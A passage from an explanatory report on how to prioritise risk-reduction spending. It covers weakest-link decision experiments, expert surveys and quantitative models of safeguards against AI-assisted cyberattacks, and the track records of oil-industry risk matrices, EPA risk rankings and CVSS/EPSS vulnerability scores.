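Another set of experiments points the other way. Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022), in *The Worst-First Heuristic*, studied projects that succeed only if two independent requirements are both met. Suppose one requirement has a 20% chance of being met and the other 40%, so the project has an 8% chance of success. Raising the 20% to 35% or the 40% to 70% would increase the project's chance to 14%, so a rational manager should have no preference. Across nine online experiments with 3,653 participants, people tended to favour improving the requirement less likely to be met, although Lewis and colleagues had expected them to choose the 30-point gain because it looks bigger.

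In the first experiment, participants could improve their chance of winning a bonus of up to a dollar by typing "ab" repeatedly. In some decisions, typing would improve the weaker link, and in others, the same amount of typing would bring an equally valuable improvement to the stronger link. People agreed to type for the weaker link 59% of the time and for the stronger link 49% of the time. In the second experiment, the researchers added one to four percentage points to the stronger link's improvement, which made it more valuable. People still typed more often for the weaker link, even though this improved their chance of winning by less.

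Participants showed the same preference when they had to accept a cut. Offered two equally harmful reductions, 59% chose to weaken the stronger link and 41% the weaker one. Lewis and colleagues think the weaker link stands out as the biggest obstacle and so attracts too much attention and worry. They use the term "worst-first heuristic" for the habit of judging improvements by their effect on that obstacle.

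Elga's volunteers and the players in the repeated game gave too little to the most dangerous risks, while the participants in Lewis's experiments erred in the other direction, giving too much weight to the least likely requirement. The results differ even though Elga and Lewis used the same mathematics, in which success depends on a product of independent probabilities.

The results conflict partly because the researchers measured error differently. Lewis and colleagues made the two options equal in value, so any consistent preference for improving the weaker link counts as a bias. In Elga's tasks, the best plan often spent most of the money on reducing one danger, so a mild preference for reducing the worst danger fell short of the best plan. The fitted weight on survival chances was low but above zero, which shows that Elga's volunteers had such a preference. They could also split the money,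 unlike people choosing between two improvements.

The size of the improvements may also matter. Lewis and colleagues found that the preference for improving the weaker link shrank when its improvement looked much smaller than the alternative (for example, 1 point against 15 rather than 8 against 9). Survival chances in Elga's tasks could be as low as 1%, where a gain of a few points is very valuable but looks trivial. People may therefore overvalue the weakest link when the two improvements look similar and undervalue it when the gap is wide. This would reconcile the two results, but it is a guess until someone varies the gap within a single experiment.

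Another possible explanation is attention. In almost all of the Lewis experiments, people who passed the comprehension and timing checks had a stronger preference for the weaker link than those who failed. Among those who failed, the preference often disappeared or reversed, apparently because they picked the bigger number. The checks excluded many people, and the second experiment, which aimed to recruit 600, analysed 248. A safety team that reads its figures carefully may therefore be more prone to the worst-first error than one that skims them.

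### Choosing between whole plans

Elga and colleagues suggest that committees compare complete plans instead of individual projects. Each plan would state how much goes to every danger and how far the plan would reduce the chance of any catastrophe. People handle price per ounce well when they shop for groceries, because the cost of a basket is the sum of its items, but they do worse when the value of each item depends on the rest. Cox recommended scoring portfolios for a similar reason. Elga and colleagues did not test their proposal.

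In one of the Lewis experiments, which had 840 participants, some chose which link of a lottery to improve, and 64% chose the weaker one. Others chose between the two complete lotteries that those improvements would have produced, and 50% chose the one whose weaker link was stronger. Presenting the same numbers as complete lotteries removed the bias toward improving the weaker link. Because the two lotteries were equally good, the experiment could not show whether people would choose the better of two unequal plans.

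Labeling each option with the total may not be enough to remove the preference for improving the weaker link. In another experiment, Lewis and colleagues told participants how each improvement would change their overall chance of winning, for example from 8% to 10%. Participants still improved the weaker link more often, by about 5 percentage points. This gap was half the size of the one in the first experiment, but the two experiments recruited participants from different websites. The preference may have survived because participants were still choosing a particular link to repair.

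Further indirect evidence comes from *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, in which Hong, Fan and Wang (2026) asked 2,640 people to play a supplier who could promote a product to one of two customers. Each customer had some chance of buying, the promotion raised that chance by a stated amount, and the supplier earned a fixed sum per sale. Half the participants also saw the chances of making no sales, one sale and two sales under each option. In one problem, a promotion would raise customer A's chance from 10% to 11% or customer B's from 5% to 10%. Participants given the extra information saw that the chance of no sales was 84.5% if they promoted to A and 81% if they promoted to B.

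This information changed what people chose but did not increase their sales. Both groups usually picked the customer whose chance of buying would rise more, which is the right choice when the goal is total sales. When the two increases were equal, both groups tended to promote to the customer who was already more likely to buy, and the extra information weakened this preference. Equal increases add the same number of sales on average whichever customer is chosen, so weakening the preference could not improve the results.

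Hong and colleagues' experiment therefore provides little evidence about problems in which survival chances multiply. It also gave people three probabilities per option, which are harder to compare than a single figure for total risk. In a direct test of Elga's proposal, people would choose between unequal plans, with and without being shown each plan's total risk.

Someone would also have to decide which plans to show. With three projects and shares in steps of 10%, there are 66 possible plans, and a shortlist of five could easily omit the best one. If everyone accepts the estimates behind the labels, a computer can find the best plan and the committee doesn't need to choose. Showing whole plans is more useful when members disagree about the estimates, because analysts can recalculate each plan's total using each member's figures and check whether the same plan is still best.

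### Constant returns and known odds

In Elga and colleagues' tasks, the last million dollars spent on a danger does as much good as the first. They call this unrealistic because returns usually diminish. When returns diminish, spreading money more evenly is often right, as in the example of monitoring and identity checks. The volunteers may have applied a sensible habit from ordinary life to a problem where it didn't fit. Their answers were still wrong for the task, since the instructions stated the returns explicitly, but the same habit might do less harm in a real safety budget.

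The volunteers also knew every probability exactly. Real estimates contain errors, and chance has often exaggerated the figures for a danger that looks exceptionally bad or exceptionally cheap to fix. Someone who suspects this has a reason to move some money away from the danger that looks most worth funding. The experiment also treated the disasters as independent, although a single event such as a war could make several of them more likely at once.

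Most participants were members of the public, and Elga and colleagues say that researchers should repeat the work with policymakers before making stronger recommendations. Lewis and colleagues, however, recruited managers for one experiment. The managers imagined that their company would earn a $100 million bonus if it finished both the sensors and the navigation software for a self-driving car in time. They read that one technology was "pretty unlikely" to be ready and that the other's chances were like a coin flip, and they translated each description into a percentage. The researchers then used those percentages to design two equally valuable improvements.

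Of the 67 managers in the analysis, 87% chose to improve the weaker link. The researchers had planned to recruit 200 people but stopped at 110 because the result was already clear. Management experience evidently does not remove the bias, at least in a hypothetical case. The researchers treated each manager's estimates as correct, so they could not measure how much harm poor estimates would add.

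## Expert ratings, rankings and probability estimates for AI safeguards

In the budget experiments, researchers gave people all the probabilities they needed. A developer choosing between a better misuse filter and an outside audit has hardly any such figures, so it asks experts, who can rate each safeguard on a scale, rank safeguards against each other, or estimate probabilities.

### Ratings that approve of almost everything

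*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts on what developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The researchers invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Respondents rated their agreement with 50 statements, each naming a safety practice, on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

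The experts approved of nearly all the practices. The average rating overall was 1.39, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings indicated disagreement.

These ratings separate the top of the list from the bottom. Assessing risks before releasing a model averaged 1.9, while notifying other AI companies averaged 0.4. But the five leading practices all scored 1.8 or 1.9. With 51 respondents, a gap of 0.1 appears if five people choose "somewhat agree" instead of "strongly agree". These scores would not help a developer choose one of the five over the others.

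This is another case of range compression, this time caused by the question. Respondents did not have to choose between practices, and the median respondent finished the survey in 11 minutes. Experts can strongly agree that companies should have audits whether they think audits would remove 2% of the risk or half of it. The scale worked well enough for the survey's purpose, which was to find out which practices had broad support.

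The scores also depend on who answers. AI company staff gave an average score of 1.54 and academics 1.16, a difference several times larger than the gaps among the highest-rated practices.

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues approached 303 experts, 76 of whom rated 27 measures. The experts said how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety (including chemical, biological and nuclear ones), and harmful bias.

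Asking about each risk separately revealed differences that a single score would have hidden. The share of experts who thought filtering a model's inputs and outputs would work ranged from 51% to 84%, depending on the risk. For reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, the range was 70% to 91%, and for independent audits before release, 62% to 87%. These percentages show how many experts think a measure works, not how well they think it works, so a measure that 87% consider slightly useful would score higher than one that 60% consider transformative.

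Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. This kept practical obstacles out of the ratings, but a budget holder has to pay for good execution. The ratings are therefore closer to estimates of what a measure would achieve if it worked perfectly, which is what the nuclear engineers asked about components, than to estimates of what an extra pound of spending would achieve.

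The same survey included a partial forced choice, in which each expert picked the ten measures that would work best in combination. Almost two thirds picked independent audits, compared with the 37% expected if everyone had chosen at random. A ban on high-stakes applications ranked higher on these lists than in the ratings, while advanced model access for vetted researchers ranked lower. Uuk and colleagues suggest that the experts consider such a ban more effective in combination with other measures. A simpler explanation is that people can approve of researcher access without including it in their top ten.

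### The same opinions as ratings and as percentages

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. These are the five risks with the highest average severity, assuming that organisations and governments add no further AI safeguards.

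| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, 2025–2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The severity scores are nearly identical, but catastrophe is 1.7 times as likely for the first risk as for the last. Averaging the levels hides this difference because it treats them as equally spaced. For physical harm, the middle level covers 1 to 99 casualties, the next goes up to a million deaths, and the top level covers anything worse.

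The intervals around the percentages show how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar experts. The average could be much further from the truth than the intervals suggest. The definition of "catastrophe" is also broad, covering any event that causes more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. By one estimate, cybercrime already causes about $500 billion in damage a year, so some of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks may refer to events far less terrible than a million deaths.

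Saeri and colleagues then asked the experts for the same estimates on the assumption that organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for both dangerous capabilities, to 12%, and competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems), to 7%.

This approach comes closer than any rating to measuring the value of safety work, but it still doesn't show which safeguard to choose. The researchers deliberately left the efforts undefined, so each expert may have imagined a different set of measures at a different cost. They also point out that the larger risks could fall by more.

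In the last question, the experts named their three biggest concerns. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 risks on this question but 20th by severity. The question format may explain only part of the difference, because experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise but could choose their top three from the whole list.

### Choosing between two safeguards at a time

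An expert who strongly agrees with all 50 practices doesn't show which ones they consider most important. Paired comparison avoids this problem by making the expert choose between two safeguards at a time, over a series of pairs. Generous and harsh raters then have equal influence.

Experts disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier answers, so analysts need a model to turn the choices into a ranking. In the Bradley-Terry model, every item i has a strength aᵢ, and

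Chance that i beats j = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(aᵢ) + exp(aⱼ))

where exp is the exponential function. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and the Elo ratings of chess players are based on it.

Suppose experts prefer monitoring to an input filter in 73% of comparisons, and prefer the filter to an identity check in 73%. Each result implies a difference in strength of about 1, because exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)) is 0.73. The difference between monitoring and the identity check is then about 2, so the model predicts that experts will prefer monitoring in 88% of comparisons between the two. If they prefer it in only 55%, a single scale doesn't describe their opinions well, and the analyst can look for the reason. An ordinary ranked list would be the same whether experts preferred the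 higher-ranked control in 51% or 99% of comparisons.

The gap between two safeguards' estimated scores shows how consistently experts prefer one to the other, not how much more risk it removes. If every expert thinks monitoring is slightly better than the filter, monitoring wins every comparison and the estimated gap grows without limit. If half the experts think monitoring removes ten times as much risk as the filter and the other half think the reverse, the gap is zero.

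The model also has no zero point. Only differences in strength affect the chance of winning, so strengths of 3, 2 and 1 give exactly the same predictions as −7, −8 and −9. The comparisons would therefore look the same whether the top safeguard was well worth its cost or a complete waste of money. If exp(a) is twice as large for one safeguard as for another, experts prefer it two times out of three, but it doesn't necessarily remove twice as much risk.

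A survey designer could partly fix this by adding "leave the money unspent" to the list of options. If experts usually prefer this option to a safeguard, they don't think the safeguard is worth buying. The wording of the question also affects what experts compare. With "Which is the better safeguard?" they compare quality, whereas with "Which would remove more risk if we spent another £100,000 on it?" they compare marginal value. The number of pairs needn't be an obstacle. The 27 measures in the survey by Uuk and colleagues form 351 pairs, and if each of the 76 experts had judged 30 of them, each pair would have received six or seven judgements.

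None of the three surveys used paired comparison, though AI researchers widely use it to rank chatbots. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) explains that modern leaderboards rank language models by pairwise votes instead of absolute scores. *DSArena* (2026) ranks models this way on data analysis and corrects for any preference for an answer based on its position on the screen.

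Safety researchers have also used comparative judgements. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) cites an experiment in which Mazzuchi, Linzey and Bruning (2008) used paired comparisons to gather expert judgements on the risks of aircraft wiring. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that people often find it easier to judge which of two traffic situations is more dangerous than to estimate the probability of a collision accurately. The same may well be true of AI safeguards, but that would need testing.

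### From a ransomware attack to a yearly loss

Experts can also supply the inputs for calculating an expected loss. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The project came from SaferAI, a non-profit that also grades AI companies. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the method.

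One model covers ransomware attacks on small companies. A criminal group breaks in through a flaw in public-facing software, steals the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The model multiplies four factors:

Expected yearly loss = number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, because the attacker has to get through every stage of the attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reuses the stage probabilities from this scenario: 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining higher privileges, 65% for moving to other machines, 90% for collecting the data, 85% for getting it out and 80% for the final damage. Their product is 8.4%. Each probability is conditional on the earlier stages succeeding, so multiplying them is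 valid even if the stages are not independent.

Murray and colleagues first estimated the factors assuming that AI gives attackers no real help, using sources such as police and industry data. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular problems from two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench contains 40 competition puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software vulnerabilities.

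Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. For each factor and each level of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. That came to about 50 sets of estimates per expert for this one scenario. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and revised their answers.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considers plausible, and multiplies the values. For example, a run with invented numbers might combine 100 groups, 50 attempts each, an 8.4% chance of success and £200,000 of damage, which gives £84 million a year. Thousands of runs produce a distribution of possible losses.

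Because this takes so much of the experts' time, Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. They asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses phishing as a case study for Bayesian networks, diagrams that link uncertain quantities so that evidence about one updates the estimates of the others. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and others that adapts techniques from aerospace and nuclear safety. It works forwards from what an AI system can do and backwards from possible harms, and accounts for how harm can grow as it spreads through society.

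### Adding a safeguard to the model

Murray and colleagues left safeguards out and assumed that attackers have full use of the AI system, because determined people can still get around most restrictions. They note that a later version could account for a safeguard by multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

That multiplier should apply only to the harm that AI adds. If s is the share of the added harm that remains,

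Loss with the safeguard = loss without AI + s × (loss with full AI access − loss without AI)

Suppose ransomware would cost £50 million a year without AI and £84 million with it. A filter that halves the added £34 million prevents £17 million of harm a year. Someone who mistakenly halved the whole £84 million would credit the filter with £42 million.

Anterola and colleagues build this kind of multiplier into a model of all cybercrime and break it into parts:

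s = access × capability × throughput × detection failure + leakage

Identity checks reduce access, and training a model to refuse harmful requests reduces the capability that attackers can use. Rate limits reduce throughput, and monitoring reduces the share of misuse that goes undetected. Leakage covers theft and similar routes that bypass the other controls, so it is added at the end and matters more as those controls improve.

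They applied the model to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model that appeared in April 2026 and has strong hacking skills. The table shows how many billions of dollars AI would add to annual cybercrime losses under different forms of access. The columns use low, central and high estimates of current cybercrime damage.

| Who can use the model | $100bn baseline | $500bn baseline | $1,000bn baseline |
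|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public online access | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public access with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted users only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| The developer's own staff | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Anterola and colleagues call their safeguard multipliers "uncited author priors", meaning their own guesses. The table shows what these guesses imply and does not measure how well filters or vetting work.

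### How uncertain the numbers are

In the ransomware scenario, human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, differing by 6% on average. They disagreed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, where the simulated experts' estimates were sometimes 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, so three factors that are each 70% too low give a product that is too low by a factor of 37. The two groups' estimates of how much AI would increase the total risk could differ more than tenfold.

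The human experts' distribution was also so skewed that more than three quarters of the simulated losses were below the average, or "expected", loss, which a few very large losses pulled up. Reporting only the average would hide this skew, but replacing it with the median would leave out most of the danger.

Two reasonable methods can also produce very different estimates. The stage probabilities imply that 8.4% of attacks succeed, but in a controlled test, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues used that 60% in their loss model. They acknowledge the sevenfold gap but do not explain it. Neither figure is obviously right, because the test used a simulated network rather than a real company's, and the stage probabilities came from a different kind of attack.

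The choice has a limited effect on their total, because the capability test determines only about a quarter of it. They calculate added losses of $67.9 billion a year for Mythos Preview and $49.9 billion even for a model that never completes the test attack. Most of the total comes from their assumptions about phishing and other simple crimes.

Ziosi and colleagues give further reasons for caution. Nobody has historical data on losing control of an advanced AI system, and discrimination and human rights violations are hard to quantify. One risk may also involve many interacting scenarios, and a single score can encourage people to stop looking for other scenarios.

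The choice of scenarios matters especially for safeguards. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that are already common, counted only economic harm, and say that entirely new attacks would need a different approach. A safeguard against a new kind of attack would therefore appear to remove no risk, however valuable it was. Anterola and colleagues leave out defenders' use of AI, and including it could lower their totals. They found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to propose a numerical limit, so they list the missing evidence instead.

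### Why state a number at all

Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call an attack "likely" may never discover that one means 8% and the other 60%. If each writes down a figure for every stage of the attack, they can find the stage they disagree about and look for evidence on it.

Numerical estimates also let people check the forecasters. If an expert gives 20 ranges and is 90% confident in each, about 18 should contain the true value. This doesn't work for AI catastrophes themselves, but many of the inputs to these estimates are measurable. For example, a company can test how many fake identities pass its checks, or how often attackers get around its filter.

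Evaluators can also use test results to estimate how much the uncertainty would shrink with more attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. The usual exact method gives a 95% interval of 3% to 56% for its true success rate. With 20 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would be 13% to 29%.

These arguments work only if people publish ranges and revisit them. Murray and colleagues found that experts varied greatly in whether they gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's. One expert apparently overlooked the value without AI and gave a figure three times lower. Models also go out of date quickly. When Murray and colleagues ran their simulations in October 2025, the best AI system solved 55% of Cybench. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected the test as too easy because scores had reached about 93%.

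Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures but think the results can help set priorities. That seems reasonable for comparisons within one scenario. Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable, because simulated experts supplied the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios, and their errors may differ in size from one scenario to another.

### When a wide range still settles the choice

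Suppose AI misuse will cost a company between £1 million and £100 million a year. A new filter would remove 30% to 50% of this loss, and an identity check at the same price would remove 5% to 10%. The filter would save more whatever the loss turns out to be, because it removes at least 30% and the identity check removes at most 10%. This is hard to see from the savings in pounds because the ranges overlap so much, with £0.3 million to £50 million for the filter and £0.05 million to £10 million for the identity check.

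The choice is easy because the size of the loss cancels out, as it did in the earlier choice between upgrading a filter and a monitor, so the new filter always saves at least three times as much. An analyst should compare the two safeguards within each draw of the simulation and report how often each one saves more. Reporting two separate ranges omits this information.

Deciding whether to buy the filter at all is harder. If it costs £2 million a year and removes 40% of the loss, it pays for itself only when the loss exceeds £5 million, and the company's estimated range for the loss runs from well below that figure to well above it. Like paired comparison, the calculation identifies the better safeguard but doesn't show that it is worth the money.

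If two safeguards address different harms, the uncertainty in their estimates doesn't cancel when they are compared. Suppose one removes £1 million to £10 million of risk and the other £3 million to £30 million, at the same price. If the errors are independent and each range is evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the second has about an 86% chance of removing more risk. A manager who has to decide today should buy the second, even though the ranges overlap.

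The cybercrime table contains both kinds of question. Its rows have the same order in every column because the baseline multiplies every row equally, so this consistency is not evidence that the order is right. The order depends on the guesses about safeguards. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting leaves between 0.1% and 0.5% of the added harm from less skilled criminals. If it left 5% instead, the central figure for vetted access would rise from $0.32 billion to about $2.7 billion. The order would not change, because public access with filters is far higher at $39.3 billion. But the verdict on vetted access would change, because the new figure is above the $1 billion a year that they use as a reference point for unacceptable harm.

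The table also omits the downsides of each restriction, including the loss to honest users who can no longer use the model. Without them, giving nobody outside the company access always ranks first. The table does help show which uncertainty is worth reducing. If the model's other assumptions hold, a better estimate of present cybercrime damage within the $100 billion to $1,000 billion range would not change the order of the options or which of them exceed $1 billion. A developer with the money for one study would learn more by testing how many criminals get through its vetting.

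## How risk scores have performed in engineering and computer security

Nobody can yet test most expert estimates about AI against events. But oil companies, environmental regulators and computer security teams have scored risks for decades. Their records show how people build and use scores in practice, and those from computer security also show which of the scored dangers occurred.

### Risk matrices in the oil industry

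Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, examined the risk matrices that petroleum engineers recommend to each other. They searched the industry's paper database for risk matrices and found 527 papers. They dropped 120 published before 2000 and, from the rest, kept 68 that promoted matrices as best practice and showed one in use. Removing repeats of the same example left 30. The sample therefore represents people who advocate risk matrices and should know how to build a good one.

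Their main test case was a slightly modified version of a published example about drilling a section of an oil well. It has six levels of probability and six of cost, and the engineers multiply the two levels. Most of the 30 papers give the worst level the highest number, so the highest product is the top priority, but five reverse the numbering, so the lowest product is. The table shows both numbering systems, with the expected loss calculated from the middle of each cost range.

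| Outcome | Probability | Cost ($ million) | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst | Expected loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | 3 | 20 (first) | 6 (second) | 1.20 (third) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | 12.5 | 15 (second) | 8 (third) | 1.25 (second) |
| Blowout | 5% | 50 | 12 (third) | 5 (first) | 2.50 (first) |

Renumbering the levels moves the blowout from last place to first, even though the risk estimates stay the same. The more common numbering ranks the risks in exactly the reverse of their order by expected loss. Thomas and colleagues assumed that a blowout would cost $50 million, but it has the highest expected loss at any cost above $25 million. The matrix puts all of these costs in its top level, which covers every loss above $20 million, even one as large as the roughly $50 billion that the Macondo blowout cost BP.

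The team also changed the boundaries between levels. They made each probability level a fixed multiple of the one below and varied the multiple, keeping 6 as the worst level. With a multiple of 2.15, the well-control problem ranks first. At 2.2 it ranks last, and the other two tie for first. At 2.25 the blowout ranks last. Engineers would have no basis for choosing 2.2 over 2.25, but the choice determines which danger gets attention.

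Thomas and colleagues counted how often such problems appeared in the papers.

| Problem | How often |
|---|---|
| Colours break at least one of Cox's rules | all 30 papers |
| Range compression | all 30 papers |
| A rare catastrophe gets a milder colour than risks with smaller expected losses | 8 papers |
| Scoring defines levels wholly or partly in words | 97% |
| Probability scores fall in the middle levels | 83%, in the six papers with enough data |

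The count of eight papers is more worrying than the others, because range compression is unavoidable in any matrix and breaking one of Cox's rules can be harmless. In the team's example of the problem, a 5% chance of losing $250 million is yellow and a 45% chance of losing $25 million is red, although the yellow risk has the larger expected loss. The papers also defined verbal levels inconsistently. One defined "frequent" as more than once a year, and another as more than once in ten years.

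The 83% figure suggests that people avoid extreme scores, since using all five levels equally would put only 60% of scores in the middle three. Only 52% of the cost scores were in the middle three, so the habit seems limited to probabilities. Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, also found that likelihood scores in industry data clustered in the centre, though some of those risks may really have been moderately likely.

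Thomas and colleagues also calculated a "lie factor", the percentage increase in the underlying quantity divided by the percentage increase in the score. Going from the third cost level to the fourth in the drilling matrix raises the typical loss by 380% and the score by 33%, for a lie factor of 11.4. Among nine papers, the highest average lie factor was 5,935. Matrices with tenfold levels have large lie factors by design and can still rank risks fairly well, so this measure can make them look worse than they are. But it does show how wrong a reader would be to treat the scores as proportional to the risks.

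When Bratvold presented the work, practitioners replied that matrices were still good communication tools, according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. He answered that with matrices "we are having the wrong conversation". The study can't settle that dispute because it examined published examples and did not track companies' later spending or accident numbers.

### Ranked risks and spending at the Environmental Protection Agency

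In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published *Unfinished Business*, in which its staff ranked environmental problems and compared the ranking with the agency's priorities. According to Hammitt's *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, the agency's resources followed the public's view of the biggest risks, as measured by opinion polls, more closely than they followed the staff's view. Hazardous air pollutants, radon in homes, climate change and damage to the ozone layer ranked higher with the staff than with the public or in the agency's priorities.

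A later head of the agency, William Reilly, made such comparisons central to setting priorities, and the ten regional offices and many states and cities made their own. Hammitt argues that a ranking of risks is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding where to spend, because extra money may remove more risk when spent on a smaller danger, as it did with the four upgrades. By that reasoning, the mismatch does not prove that the EPA was wasting money.

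The EPA staff also based their ranking on residual risk, the risk that remains under existing controls. A problem such as contaminated drinking water may rank low because the agency already spends heavily on it, and moving that money elsewhere could bring the risk back. A mismatch between residual risk and total spending is therefore weak evidence about where to spend the next dollar.

The ranking also depends on how the staff divide up the problems. Air pollution may rank near the top as one item, but if they split it into ozone, carbon monoxide, fine particles and other pollutants, some will rank high and others low. No rule determines the right division. Hammitt prefers to rank actions because an analyst can group those with similar cost-effectiveness and split any group whose members turn out to differ.

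The public's ranking is not necessarily a mistake either. Hammitt describes a national survey in which people chose between life-saving programmes. For some pairs, the median respondent preferred one programme only if it saved twice as many lives as the other. Reducing radon in homes, for example, had to save twice as many lives as a workplace smoking ban. People cared whether those at risk could control the risk and whether the funding was fair. For some pairs, however, an estimated 30 to 40% of respondents preferred a programme that saved only a twentieth to a hundredth as many lives as the alternative. Values might explain a twofold difference, but a hundredfold difference seems more likely to come from inattention to the numbers.

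Ranking actions requires more information than ranking risks, including how well each measure works, what it costs and whether it makes another risk worse. Hammitt accepts a ranking of risks as a shortcut when the largest risks are also the cheapest to reduce.

Even a ranking of actions by immediate risk reduction can leave out the value of learning. Suppose a new clean-up technology has a 50% chance of removing all the risk at a polluted site and otherwise does nothing, while a standard one at the same price reliably removes 80%. For a single site, the standard technology is better. If there are ten similar sites, and the first trial reveals whether the new technology works at all of them, the agency should try it at one site first. This would remove 8.6 sites' worth of risk on average, against 8 if the agency used the standard technology at every site.

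### Two scores for software flaws

Software patching comes closer than environmental policy to meeting Hammitt's condition. A patch normally removes the whole flaw, so the most dangerous flaws are often the best ones to fix first. Organisations still have to choose which flaws to fix. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which companies fixed about 15% of their open flaws in a month.

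Many companies choose by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the calculation. In the widely used version 3, for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component,

Severity = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

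Exploitability = 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges × user interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

The four exploitability factors describe how an attacker gets in. C, I and A describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether data stay correct) and availability. An assessor picks a word such as "low" or "high" for each factor, and the standard sets the number for that word. Exploitability is 3.9, impact is 5.9 and severity is 9.8 for every flaw that an attacker can exploit easily over the internet, without an account or a victim's click, to do the highest level of damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

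The CVSS formula does not include the likelihood of an attack. Empirical Security's *EPSS*, a post by the company that now develops the rival score, points out that CVSS's own documentation describes it as a measure of technical severity, not risk. Many security staff still expect attackers to use any flaw with a high score.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days. Its developers train a statistical model on past attacks, using variables such as published attack code, the software's maker and online discussion, and update the scores daily. The third version used 1,477 variables and 6.4 million attack records from network sensors.

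EPSS scores are probabilities, so a team can combine them to estimate the chance of at least one attack on a server with many flaws. Severity scores don't allow this. The estimate is useful only if the probabilities are accurate. Jacobs and colleagues checked their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. EPSS scored 0.016, where 0 is perfect. Attackers targeted about 4% of flaws in the test month, so a forecast of 4% for every flaw would have scored about 0.04.

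### Patching by severity or by probability

Jacobs and colleagues scored all published flaws on 1 December 2022 and compared the scores with the attacks that sensors recorded over the next 30 days. They define a strategy's coverage as the share of exploited flaws it would patch, and its effort as the share of all flaws it would patch. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* gives a similar comparison for the 2025 version.

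| Comparison | Strategy | Effort | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3, equal effort | CVSS 9.1 or above | about 15% | 33.5% |
| | EPSS, highest scores | about 15% | 90.4% |
| Version 3, equal coverage | CVSS 7 or above | 58.1% | 82.1% |
| | EPSS 0.088 or above | 7.3% | about 82% |
| Version 4, equal coverage | CVSS 7 or above | 50.7% | 74.6% |
| | EPSS, highest scores | 6% | about 75% |

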